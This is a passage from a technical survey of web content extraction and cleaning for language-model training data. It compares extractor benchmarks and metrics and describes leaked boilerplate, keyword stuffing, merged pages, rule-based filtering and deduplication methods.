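    Lemon juice 1 tbsp 2 tbsp
    Related posts
    Ten-Minute Flatbread
    How to Sharpen a Kitchen Knife
    Five Days in Lisbon
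```

A is a coherent recipe without quantities. B has the quantities but drifts off to Lisbon.

Extractors with almost the same F1 can differ widely in how much unwanted text they keep. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 extractors on a new benchmark, where resiliparse had an F1 of 0.797 and trafilatura 0.791. Resiliparse had higher recall (0.863 against 0.793), and trafilatura had higher precision (0.852 against 0.783). Foley also chose short phrases from each page that a correct extraction must contain, and others that it must not. Resiliparse returned 22.8% of the forbidden phrases and trafilatura returned 6.6%.

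Bags of words also inflate scores, as Weninger, Palacios and colleagues (2018) point out in *Web Content Extraction*, because a "the" from a cookie notice can make up for a "the" missing from the article. They ignore word order too. If an extractor read the ingredient table column by column, all 66 words would survive and F1 would be a perfect 1.0, but a reader couldn't tell which quantity belonged to which ingredient.

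ROUGE-N reduces both problems by counting runs of N consecutive tokens instead of single words. Ma and colleagues use N = 5. The soup reference has 62 runs of five words, and only 43 of them appear in the column-by-column version, so its score falls to 0.69. A and B still tie at 0.81. A related measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Ma and colleagues rejected it because it is very slow to compute on long pages.

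Liu and colleagues decided against relying on the share of blocks an extractor labels correctly, because blocks vary so much in size. An extractor could label hundreds of one-word menu items correctly, miss the single block containing a 2,000-word article, and still get a high score.

Code, formulas and tables need measures of their own. For code and formulas, Ma and colleagues use edit similarity:

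EditSim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − EditDist(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here EditDist is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and |s| is a string's length. Take two lines of Python:

```
if hot:
    stir()
```

The two lines have 18 characters, counting the line break. An extractor that strips the four spaces of indentation scores 1 − 4/18, or 0.78, although the result is no longer valid Python.

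The measure for tables, TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity), has the same form but compares trees of table, row and cell nodes. The ingredient table has 17 nodes (one table, four rows and twelve cells). Losing the "For 4" column would remove four cells and give a score of 1 − 4/17, or 0.76. If an extractor turned the table into plain lines of text, the score would be close to zero even if it kept every word, because there would be no tree to compare.

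### CleanEval and Dragnet

For the 2007 CleanEval competition, 23 master's students cleaned web pages by hand, including 684 English test pages. The organisers found the pages by searching Google for four common words at a time, which favours pages with long stretches of text. Such pages contain little boilerplate, so the benchmark is a weak test of boilerplate removal.

Yeoh and Wang (2022), in *GROWN+UP*, quantified this by scoring tools on CleanEval and Dragnet with the same measure, based on the longest common sequence of words:

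| Method | CleanEval F1 | Dragnet F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 89.8 | 64.9 |
| goose | 82.9 | 76.1 |
| Readability | 90.2 | 82.2 |
| Web2Text | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| BoilerNet | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Perfect choice of blocks | 97.9 | 99.4 |

On CleanEval, a program that removes nothing scores only 8.1 points below a perfect filter, and goose, a cautious article extractor, scores even lower than that program. On Dragnet, the gap between removing nothing and filtering perfectly is 34.5 points, so the scores separate good tools from bad ones far better. But some of that separation may come from Dragnet's reference texts, which include comments. Web2Text and BoilerNet were trained on Dragnet pages and could learn to keep comments, while Readability uses fixed rules and could not.

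### The merged benchmark of 2023

Bevendorff and colleagues combined CleanEval, Dragnet and six other datasets into a collection of 3,985 pages, which later papers call WCEB. They ran 14 extractors on it, along with five simple converters that keep all text. They measured a page's complexity as the share of its words that are boilerplate, meaning words outside the reference text. On the least complex quarter of pages, a converter that keeps all text outranked seven of the 14 extractors.

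Rule-based tools did well overall, and neural ones did rather poorly. Readability had the highest median score of any single tool, but Trafilatura had the highest mean, according to its documentation.

WCEB also inherited the inconsistencies of its sources. According to Bournonville and colleagues, the 2023 study excluded user comments from its definition of main content, but they found comments in the references of CETD, CleanEval and Dragnet, which together supply 71% of the pages. Most of the collection is also in English, which hides how much extraction quality can vary by language. When Bournonville and colleagues added news pages in five languages, trafilatura had an F1 of 0.883 on the English pages and 0.555 on the Chinese ones.

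### WebMainBench

WebMainBench is larger and more recent. Ma and colleagues drew 90% of its 7,887 pages at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular sites. One annotator marked the main content in each page's HTML, a second corrected the result, and a senior inspector settled any differences. The last three columns show separate scores for a subset of 545 pages rich in code, formulas and tables.

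| Extractor | All pages (ROUGE-5 F1) | Forum-like pages (ROUGE-5 F1) | Code (edit similarity) | Formulas (edit similarity) | Tables (TEDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.818 | 0.767 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| trafilatura | 0.636 | 0.575 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| resiliparse | 0.623 | 0.535 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Resiliparse scored 0.02 on tables because it writes them as plain text, which leaves TEDS almost nothing to compare. The score doesn't mean that it lost 98% of their contents. The low scores on code probably have a similar cause, since missing indentation alone would lower them much less. Ma and colleagues note that resiliparse often omits the markers around code blocks, and scoring software that relies on those markers may find no code.

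Liu and colleagues later tested a newer version of the model on 7,809 of these pages and reported a score of 0.878, against 0.640 for trafilatura, 0.629 for resiliparse and 0.478 for jusText. They also reported 0.604 for html2text, which converts a page to Markdown without filtering. By this measure, trafilatura and resiliparse are hardly better than no filtering, and jusText is worse. That seems too harsh, given how much boilerplate these tools remove, but they also lose a lot of text that WebMainBench's annotators kept.

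### WCXB

WCXB is the most recent of these benchmarks and is separate from the similarly named WCEB. Its website, the Web Content Extraction Benchmark, was the source of the running times in the previous section. Foley collected 2,008 pages between September 2025 and March 2026 and sorted them into seven types. Claude, a language model, drafted the reference texts and reviewed them in four further passes. Only one person checked the changes, so there is no measure of how far human annotators would agree.

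These are the word-level F1 scores on the 1,497 pages of the development set, the part that developers may use to tune their tools:

| Page type | Pages | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | resiliparse | trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 793 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Documentation | 91 | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.888 |
| Service | 165 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| Forum | 113 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.758 | 0.575 |
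| Collection | 117 | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.518 |
| Listing | 99 | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.620 | 0.550 |
| Product | 119 | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.608 | 0.562 |
| All | 1,497 | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.797 | 0.791 |

A collection here is a grid of products, and a listing is an index with a summary of each item. Service pages advertise a business in several sections.

Extraction is close to solved for articles, at least by this lenient measure. Other page types are much harder, often because rules that work on articles fail on them. For example, many extractors remove elements whose class names refer to comments. This is reasonable on a news site if comments count as boilerplate, but on a forum the comments are the main content.

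The overall score depends heavily on the mix of pages. Articles make up 53% of the development set, and resiliparse leads trafilatura by 0.6 points overall. If every page type had equal weight, its lead would be about five points.

### Why MinerU-HTML's lead varies

MinerU-HTML leads trafilatura by 18 points on WebMainBench. On WCEB, Ma and colleagues report a lead of less than two points (0.800 against 0.783). The lead is smaller mostly because trafilatura scores 15 points higher on WCEB than on WebMainBench, while MinerU-HTML scores two points lower.

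One likely reason that MinerU-HTML has a smaller lead on WCEB than on WebMainBench is that WCEB consists largely of news and blog articles. In Liu and colleagues' breakdown of WebMainBench by format, its lead is 12 points on news articles, 27 on forums and 32 on lists. But even 12 points is far more than its lead on WCEB, so page type can't be the whole explanation.

Page age probably also matters. Many WCEB pages date from 2007 to 2019, and older pages tend to be easier for rule-based tools. Weninger and colleagues compared news pages from 2000 and 2015 and found that main content fell from 46% to 20% of all text. An extractor from 2001 had a precision of 76% on the older pages and 21% on the newer ones, barely better than keeping all the text.

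Formatting seems to matter less. WCEB's references are plain text, so well-formed tables and code don't raise MinerU-HTML's score there. But on WebMainBench, switching trafilatura's output from plain text to HTML converted to Markdown raised its score by only three points.

The remaining explanation for MinerU-HTML's 18-point lead over trafilatura is the definition of main content. The same team built MinerU-HTML and wrote WebMainBench's annotation rules, and its prompt for labelling the training pages contains similar rules, such as keeping the text of comments but not the usernames. The model therefore learned roughly the definition that the benchmark tests, whereas trafilatura's developers had no reason to follow it. A user who agrees with those rules has good reason to prefer MinerU-HTML, but the lead is not a neutral measure of how well the two tools clean web pages.

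Results for magic-html, a rule-based extractor, fit the same pattern. OpenDataLab publishes both magic-html and MinerU-HTML. Magic-html scores higher than trafilatura on WebMainBench (0.714 vs. 0.640) but lower on WCXB (0.719 vs. 0.791).

WCXB has the same problem, since Foley also developed rs-trafilatura, the top-scoring tool, and tuned it on the development set. Foley also rechecked reference texts by hand wherever the best extractor scored badly. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but if the best extractor was rs-trafilatura, the corrections would tend to favour it. It is some reassurance that rs-trafilatura also beat trafilatura, by 0.903 to 0.841, on a separate test set of 511 pages that Foley kept out of the tuning. But Foley did not run MinerU-HTML on those pages, so the top two tools can be compared only on the development set.

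WCXB is probably the fairest of these benchmarks for comparing MinerU-HTML with trafilatura and resiliparse, because its author made none of the three. MinerU-HTML scores 3.6 points higher than trafilatura on WCXB and 3.0 points higher than resiliparse. Only training experiments can show whether a lead of that size makes for a better language model.

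## Leftover menus, keyword stuffing and merged pages in web corpora

Anyone repairing a corpus needs to know which kinds of bad text it contains, because a better extractor can fix only some of them. F1 scores are useful for comparing extractors, but they don't identify these kinds.

| Kind of bad text | Where it arises | What a perfect extractor would return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked boilerplate | Extractor | None of it |
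| Lost content | Extractor | The missing text |
| Flattened tables and code | Extractor | The same words with their layout |
| Truncated content | Website or crawler | The same fragment |
| Keyword stuffing | Page owner | Nothing if it sits in a footer, all of it if it sits in the article |
| Merged page | Website | Every document on the page, one after another |

Much of the evidence on how common leftover menus, keyword stuffing and merged pages are comes from language models that label documents in bulk. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 23.6 billion Common Crawl documents, with text extracted by resiliparse. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a scheme called WebOrganizer to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and format. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues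 (2026) labelled three billion documents from several corpora, most of them in European languages other than English. In all three projects, the labelling model receives the extracted text without the HTML, so it has to infer what the original page looked like.

### Leaked boilerplate

Leaked boilerplate, the site text that an extractor wrongly keeps, does little harm at the top or bottom of a document. In the middle, it splits a passage in two:

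```
Rinse the lentils until the water runs clear, then simmer them
with the chopped onion for twenty minutes.
Share this recipe   Pin   Print
You may also like: Five Days in Lisbon
Stir in the lemon juice at the end, because long boiling turns
it bitter.
```

Essential-Web has a category called Extraction Artifacts. Its label "Irrelevant Content" covers leaked headers, footers, menus and sidebars, which a visitor to the page would have seen. A separate label, "Leftover HTML", covers stray tags and code that were not visible on the page.

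A privacy policy is harder to classify because its wording may match a cookie notice almost exactly. But if the page exists to present the policy, the policy is its main content, and a perfect extractor would return it. Idahl and colleagues give such pages the content type "boilerplate", which describes the writing and doesn't imply an extraction error.

They also grade each document by its share of real content. The top grade requires at least 90%, the next 70–89%, and "mixed content" 40–69%. By word count, the WET-style dump of the lentil soup page is 58% content, since 66 of its 114 words belong to the recipe. Removing only the footer of search terms raises that to 69%, still just within "mixed content". The scale doesn't account for where the boilerplate appears, so a document can get the top grade even if share buttons interrupt its most important sentence.

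The best evidence on how much boilerplate remains after extraction is probably the precision scores from Foley's benchmark. They imply that about 22% of the words resiliparse returned, and about 15% of those trafilatura returned, were not in the reference text. These are rates before any filtering, so they don't apply directly to a finished corpus.

### Lost and truncated content

When an extractor drops main content, the remaining text sometimes contains a clue:

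```
Red Lentil Soup with Lemon

Use the quantities in the table below, and double them for guests.
Rinse the lentils until the water runs clear, then simmer them
with the chopped onion for twenty minutes.
```

The reader can tell that a table is missing here, but not in the recipe. The original recipe never mentions its table, so when jusText removes it, the author seems to have forgotten to give quantities. Neither a person nor a labelling model could detect that loss from the text alone. On Foley's benchmark, whose annotations allow comparison with the full page, resiliparse lost about 14% of the reference words and trafilatura about 21%.

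Truncated content looks similar, but the missing text never reached the extractor:

```
Why Lemon Juice Turns Bitter

We simmered six pots of soup for an hour and tasted them every
ten minutes. The first surprise came when ...

Subscribe to read the rest of this article.
```

The website may have withheld the rest of the article from visitors who haven't paid, or the crawler may have stopped downloading. A better extractor could remove the subscription notice but not restore the missing text.

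Common Crawl's size limit now truncates few ordinary web pages. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, reports that the higher limit introduced in March 2025 reduced the share of truncated HTML files from 2.2% to 0.04%. But the crawls behind Essential-Web and Dolma 3's web text all predate the change.

PDFs fare much worse. Foppiano studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, for which another project had downloaded complete copies. Common Crawl had truncated 23% of the files, and these held 63% of the text. To see how much of that text was still readable, Foppiano cut the complete copies at 1 MiB, Common Crawl's limit at the time, and ran two common PDF readers on the fragments. One recovered 11.4% of the text and the other 1.4%, so between 55% and 62% of the whole collection's text could not be recovered.

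The two readers also failed in different ways on truncated files. The first opened 98.9% of them but found no text in 72.4%, while the second failed to open 96.7%. A pipeline that counts opened files would report almost no problem with the first reader. Even the current 5 MiB limit would have cut off files containing 30% of the text.

Essential-Web has two sets of labels for incomplete text. "Truncated" is a document type, and the dataset card, Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, gives paywalled sites and image galleries as examples. A separate category, Missing Content, describes signs of a gap:

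| Label | Sign in the text | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Snippets | An ellipsis, or a paragraph that stops | Teasers, search results, a paywall, the crawl limit |
| Click Here References | "Download here" with nothing to download | Links reduced to plain text |
| Incoherent Flow | A jump that the reader can't follow | Lost content, perhaps leaked boilerplate or a merged page |
| Missing Images or Figures | A placeholder, or a reference to a picture | Text-only extraction |
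| Missing Referenced Data | "See Table 3" with no table | A dropped table |

The labels describe symptoms, and several errors can produce the same symptom, so a high count of "Incoherent Flow" would not show whether a corpus needs a better extractor.

### Flattened tables and code

In a flattened table or block of code, the words survive but the layout that gave them meaning does not. The lentil table stays readable as a run of words because every row is complete, but this baking table has gaps:

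```
| Cake   | 20 cm tin | 23 cm tin | 26 cm tin |
| Lemon  | 35 min    |           | 50 min    |
| Ginger |           | 45 min    | 55 min    |
```

If an extractor separates cells with spaces and skips empty ones, it produces:

```
Cake 20 cm tin 23 cm tin 26 cm tin
Lemon 35 min 50 min
Ginger 45 min 55 min
```

Readers can no longer tell which tin the 50 minutes apply to, and the obvious reading, that the first two times belong to the first two tins, is wrong. Filters that look for strange characters or repeated lines would not detect the error.

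Code can also become ambiguous. In this Python program the cook stirs and tastes every pot, then serves once at the end:

```
for pot in pots:
    stir(pot)
    taste(pot)
serve()
```

Without the indentation, `serve()` might belong inside the loop or after it. A programmer would guess correctly here, but only because the function names make the order obvious.

Essential-Web groups badly parsed tables with broken formulas and encoding errors under "Text Extraction Errors". It has no separate label for flattened code. Pages that were originally just lists of data, such as datasheets, instead get the document type "Structured Data".

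The subject labels roughly indicate how many documents are at risk. In a sample of 102.6 million documents, a filter for computing subjects and suitable page types kept 4.9%, and a filter for mathematics kept 0.5%. So although these errors affect a small part of the web, they affect much of its material on those subjects. This is presumably why two mathematics corpora, OpenWebMath and FineMath, use text re-extracted from the web pages with tools made for mathematical notation. There is no comparable figure for tables, which appear on pages about every subject.

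### Keyword stuffing

Keyword stuffing is the repetition or listing of search terms to raise a page's ranking. The footer on the lentil soup page is the easy form. The harder form sits in the article itself:

```
Looking for an easy lentil soup recipe? This easy lentil soup recipe
is the best lentil soup recipe for a quick lentil soup. If you love
lentil soup, try our lentil soup recipe tonight, because no other
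lentil soup recipe is as easy as this lentil soup.
```

The phrase "lentil soup" occurs eight times and makes up about a third of the text. A perfect extractor would keep the paragraph, and so would jusText. At least 17 of the 47 words are stopwords, a share well above the threshold that the footer failed to meet.

The definition depends on the owner's purpose, which the text doesn't record, so labellers have to infer it. A useful test is to delete the repetitions and check whether the reader loses any information. The paragraph above would shrink to something like "This lentil soup is easy and quick", and the reader would lose nothing.

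A glossary of pulses may contain the word "lentil" fifty times, but it is not keyword stuffing, because each entry explains something new. A tag cloud, which lists a site's subjects as links, is harder to classify. It counts as boilerplate rather than keyword stuffing because it helps visitors navigate the site, but its extracted text may be identical to a list of stuffed keywords.

Essential-Web's "Spam / Ads" label covers keyword stuffing along with other spam and promotional text, so counting pages with this label would include many that have no stuffing. It would also miss some stuffed pages. For example, the model would probably label a useful recipe with one stuffed paragraph "Tutorial", the type that includes recipes, because the page is still mainly a recipe. Idahl and colleagues also have no separate label for keyword stuffing, but their ratings for information density and commercial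 bias cover related faults.

Keyword-stuffed pages may become harder to count as more site owners write with language models. Someone who once repeated "lentil soup" eight times can now generate dozens of fluent pages around the phrase, without the repetition that makes older keyword stuffing easy to spot. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% in the most-linked group. The least-linked group includes hair salons, dog walkers and other small businesses with good reasons to want help with their writing, so these figures don't measure spam.

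### Spam phrases in tokenizers

Search spam also appears in the vocabularies of commercial models. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together in a large sample. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in that sample.

After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the researcher Tianle Cai listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. Yang (2024) reported in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* that only three of them were common in everyday conversation. The others were mostly phrases from gambling and pornography.

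Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the problem more systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They trained a model to recognise such tokens and applied it to the vocabularies of GPT and 23 other language models. GPT's vocabulary was the worst, with more than 23% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters referring to pornography or online gambling.

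This is good evidence that the sample used to build the tokenizer contained a great deal of Chinese spam. It is weaker evidence about the text OpenAI trained the model on, because a developer can clean that text more thoroughly after setting the vocabulary. It is also hard to estimate the share of spam pages from this evidence, because a few networks of sites can repeat the same phrase many thousands of times.

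### Merged pages

A merged page has one web address but contains the text of several separate documents. Hilltop Kitchen's archive for March might read:

```
Hilltop Kitchen: March

Red Lentil Soup with Lemon
This soup needs one pot and half an hour. [...] Stir in the lemon juice at the end, because long boiling turns it bitter.

Five Days in Lisbon
We landed late on Friday and took the last tram up the hill. [...]

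How to Sharpen a Kitchen Knife
Wet the stone first, and keep the angle shallow. [...]
```

The text jumps from soup to Lisbon, much as it does when an extractor fails to remove the related-posts list, but the archive contains a full travel diary rather than only titles.

Other merged pages vary in how they choose their documents and how much of each they include:

| Page | What connects the documents | How much of each appears |
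|---|---|---|
| Monthly archive | Date | The full post or its opening |
| Tag page | Subject | The full post or its opening |
| Search results | A word in the query | A few words around the match |
| Feed | Recency | The full post or its opening |

A tag page for "soups" would stay roughly on one subject, but a page of search results can merge truncated excerpts about unrelated subjects. A search for "lemon" might return a line from the soup recipe that stops mid-sentence, followed by one about a lemon tree in a Lisbon courtyard.

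Merged pages also repeat text. The soup post could appear at its own address, in the March archive, under two tags and on the home page, each time with different text around it. Removing identical documents would leave all five copies in place because no two of the pages match exactly.

None of the available labels corresponds to merged pages. The nearest is "Content Listing", which Essential-Web adopted from WebOrganizer. Wettig and colleagues define it as an overview of content used for navigation, such as a sitemap, product catalogue, search results page or news listing. The label therefore covers some merged pages, such as search results, but also sitemaps, which join no documents. It would probably miss other merged pages, such as an archive of complete posts, which is meant for reading and would more naturally be labelled "Personal Blog". So even an exact count of content listings would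 not give the number of merged pages.

Sorting documents automatically by similarity is unlikely to find them either. Wettig and colleagues grouped their corpus into 24 clusters using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), the clusters scored 0.46 against the researchers' own topic categories but only 0.13 against their format categories, so a page of twelve soup posts would probably be grouped with soup recipes.

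Lv, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct classification. They divided *LongWanjuan*, their corpus of long English and Chinese texts, into holistic texts, which are complete works such as books and papers; aggregated texts, which gather shorter pieces or long lists; and chaotic texts, which make little sense as a whole. An archive of full posts would usually be aggregated, and a garbled page chaotic. However, the scheme covers only long texts, and its labels depend on how a text reads rather than how it was produced, so a string of unrelated posts might look chaotic even if every post is well written.

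### Listicles and forum threads

A page can be treated as merged if its parts could move to separate addresses without confusing someone who reads only one of them. The March archive meets this test because each post already has its own address.

A listicle such as "Nine Soups for a Cold Night" is better treated as one loosely connected document than as a merged page. Its items may be independent and in no particular order, but one person normally wrote them all for one purpose, with an introduction that applies to all nine. If the site had assembled the list automatically from the openings of nine existing recipes, it would be a tag page with a different title.

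A forum thread is usually one document with several authors, because a reply such as "No, those go mushy" makes no sense without the question above it. Threads can move far from the topic of their first post, but the participants cause that change and often signal it. A page listing a forum's latest threads, however, is a merged page because its entries are unrelated.

Comments under a recipe likewise belong with it if the annotation rules count them as main content. They are also hard to label automatically. Wettig and colleagues originally had separate formats for comment sections and discussion forums, but merged them because the models' predictions were so uncertain between the two.

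### How reliable the labels are

Hojel and colleagues release labels for every document in Essential-Web, but their paper and dataset card give no totals for leaked boilerplate, missing content, spam or content listings. Anyone can count these from the data, though the usefulness of the counts would depend on the accuracy of the labels, which varies a lot between categories.

To measure it, Hojel and colleagues compared several models with two reference labellers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. They used a variant of Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In symbols,

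κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate expected by chance. Each labeller could give a document one or two labels per category, and one label in common counted as agreement.

EAI-Distill-0.5b, the small model that labelled the corpus, was trained on labels from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that the researchers considered as a teacher but found too slow.

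| Category | DeepSeek-V3 | Teacher | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Artifacts | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Missing Content | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Document type (WebOrganizer's list) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The small model does badly on extraction artifacts, but it recognises document types as well as its teacher does, so counts of "Spam / Ads", "Content Listing" and "Truncated" should be fairly dependable. A good average over 25 types could still hide poor results for a rare one.

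Hojel and colleagues point out that kappa exaggerates this drop. The small model agreed with the reference labellers on 79% of documents, against 93% for the teacher. But chance alone would have produced 71% agreement for the small model, which leaves

κ = (0.79 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.28

or 0.27 before rounding of the inputs.

Chance agreement is so high because one label, almost certainly "No Artifacts", dominates. The teacher's chance agreement of 75% gives a rough estimate of that label's share. If both labellers gave each document one label and used the labels in the same proportions, the dominant label would cover about 86% of documents, since 0.86 × 0.86 is 0.74 and the rarer labels add the remaining 0.01. The other 14% or so, roughly 3.3 billion documents across the corpus, would have some artifact or be impossible to judge. Second labels would change the arithmetic, but this estimate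 is still likely to be more informative than the small model's own labels. By the same estimate, a program that marked every document as clean would agree with the reference labellers about 86% of the time, more often than the small model did.

More training would probably not have helped. The small model's kappa on extraction artifacts was 0.28 after 12 billion tokens of training and 0.27 after 82 billion. Its output format may matter more. To save time, Hojel and colleagues removed the instructions from its input and reduced its output to a short list of codes. They concluded that little was lost, because the average kappa over eight categories hardly changed in a test. But kappa fell from 0.31 to 0.20 for extraction artifacts and from 0.64 to 0.50 for missing content, and gains in other categories offset these losses in the average.

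If a text exceeds 30,000 characters, the model receives only its beginning, a random part of the middle and its end. These excerpts would often omit the points where separate pages were merged into a long one, and could make a well-ordered book look disjointed.

The reference labels may also be wrong. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents in four categories and found that each person agreed more with the language models than with the other people. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Hojel and colleagues took these results as support for using models as the reference, although models could also agree with one another because they share the same tendencies. The four categories did not include extraction artifacts or missing content, so the study did not compare the models' labels for either with human labels.

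Idahl and colleagues' labels have a similar weakness. Their largest model scored 0.779 for overall agreement with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents, but they acknowledge that the two models may share errors. Their comparisons between corpora are still useful, because a consistent bias would affect both corpora. Among German corpora, they found more fragments and corrupted documents in HPLT 3.0 than in the more heavily filtered FineWeb-2. They also checked 10,000 documents from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC and found incomplete texts even in the "high" tier, so a classifier that looks for well-written, informative text can evidently give incomplete text a good score.

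### Audits by people

Human audits are older and much smaller. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) had people rate samples from 205 collections in five large web datasets, with each collection covering one language or language pair. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. The worst results were in languages with little text online. The errors included text in the wrong language and strings that were not language, so the audit does not show how many errors came from extraction.

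Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other site. Some of the patents were machine translations, and others were scanned from paper and converted to text by character-recognition software. The garbled words in these patents were already in the HTML, so no extractor could have corrected them.

### Shares of documents and shares of text

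Estimates of how common bad text is also depend on whether they count documents or tokens. Essential-Web assigns one set of labels to each document, while WebOrganizer's overview of formats measures each format in tokens. The two measures can differ greatly. In Foppiano's collection of PDFs, 3% of the documents that contained any text held half of the text. Web pages vary less in length than PDFs, but the same effect should apply to them.

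The difference between a page type's share of documents and its share of tokens matters most for merged pages, which tend to be long. If 2% of the documents in a corpus were monthly archives, each eight times as long as an ordinary page, they would supply 14% of the tokens. Error pages and empty search results are short, so they would make up little of a model's training text even if the corpus contained a great many of them.

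## Filtering and deduplication after extraction

To remove the bad text left after extraction, developers use fixed rules, deduplication, classifiers and, more recently, small language models that edit the text. Some of these methods work on one line at a time and others on a whole document, which largely determines which errors they can catch.

### Rules for whole documents

Many pipelines use rules that DeepMind published in 2021 with its language model Gopher. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran a reproduction of them on one page from each of 10.3 million websites:

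| Feature | A page passes if | Pages that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has 50 to 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Repetition | repeated text stays below several limits | 13.4% |
| Common words | it contains at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | 9.7% |
| Letters | over 80% of its words contain a letter | 3.5% |
| Ellipses | under 30% of its lines end in one | 1.1% |
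| Word length | the average is 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |
| Symbols | it has under one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | 0.1% |
| Bullet points | under 90% of its lines start with one | 0.04% |

The repetition limits cover both lines and phrases. For example, a page fails if repeated lines make up more than 30% of its lines, or if its most common two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of its characters.

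Rules like these catch pages that are almost entirely bad text. In the keyword-stuffed paragraph from the previous section, "lentil soup" makes up about 35% of the characters, so a page with nothing else on it would fail. But if the owner of Hilltop Kitchen added that paragraph to the lentil soup recipe, the share would drop to about 17%, and the page would pass with the paragraph still in it.

The rules can also reject a good page because of how an extractor formatted it. As plain text, the complete recipe has 66 words and passes every test. jusText's version, which lacks the table, has 46 words and is too short. A version with the table in Markdown may also fail, because a filter that splits words at spaces counts the table's 16 vertical bars as words, which lowers the share of words containing a letter from 88% to 71%.

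### Rules for single lines

C4's best-known rule keeps only lines that end in sentence-ending punctuation, such as a full stop or question mark. On the WET-style dump of the soup page, this removes the menu, the related posts and the search terms, but also the title and the whole ingredient table, leaving only the paragraph. The same rule would remove nearly every line of a Python program.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, wrote more selective rules. They had extracted their pages with trafilatura but still found navigation buttons and social media counters scattered through the text. After inspecting the data by hand, they settled on these rules:

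- Drop a line if it is mostly capitals, contains only digits, is a counter such as "3 likes", or has only one word.
- Edit a line of up to ten words if it contains a known phrase, such as "sign-in" at the start, "Read more..." at the end, or "items in cart" anywhere.
- Discard the whole document if the flagged lines contain more than 5% of its words.

Here is what they do to three versions of the soup page:

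| Version | Total words | Flagged words | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe with each table row on one line | 66 | none | 0% | Kept whole |
| WET-style dump | 114 | Home, Recipes, About, Shop, Subscribe | 4.4% | Kept without those five lines |
| Recipe with each table cell on its own line | 66 | Ingredient, Onions, 1, 2 | 6.1% | Discarded |

The WET-style dump narrowly passes the filter, and it still contains "Skip to content", the related posts and the search terms. One more menu item, such as "Contact", would raise the flagged share to 5.2%, and the filter would discard the recipe.

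The discarded version contains no boilerplate. If the recipe were twice as long, the same four words would make up only 3% of it and the page would be kept, but its ingredient list would give quantities for the lentils and lemon juice and omit the onions.

### Line-level deduplication

Deduplication can remove menus without a description of what they look like. Line-level deduplication counts how often each line occurs across a large set of documents and deletes the most frequent lines. A site usually repeats its menu on every page, and "Skip to content" appears on many sites, whereas a full sentence from a recipe is normally unique. Unlike Olmo 3's repeated-passage step, line-level deduplication also works on very short lines.

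*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the aggressive line-level deduplication that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Meta deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. When its researchers inspected the results, they found that this had removed menus and cookie warnings, but also high-quality text that appeared often. They kept the step because it strongly improved their models in tests.

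Deduplicating by line can delete good text. A recipe line such as "1 onion, chopped" probably appears on thousands of pages, and deleting it everywhere would leave thousands of recipes incomplete. Onions would still appear in many other sentences in the training data, which may be why the damage did not outweigh the benefit.

Developers still use the technique. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German language model for phones, includes a filter that discards highly duplicated lines. It also drops lines that overuse certain keywords, so it could catch some keyword stuffing that Gopher's document-wide limits miss.

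### Near-copies and repeated passages

Other forms of deduplication compare whole documents or long passages. To find near-copies, most pipelines use a method called MinHash. It treats a document as a set of short word sequences and estimates how similar two sets A and B are:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of sequences the documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the software reduces each document to a list of numbers called hashes. For any position in the list, the probability that two documents have the same number is about J. Penedo and colleagues computed 9,000 hashes per document for RefinedWeb, divided them into 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as duplicates if all 20 hashes matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of that is

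P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

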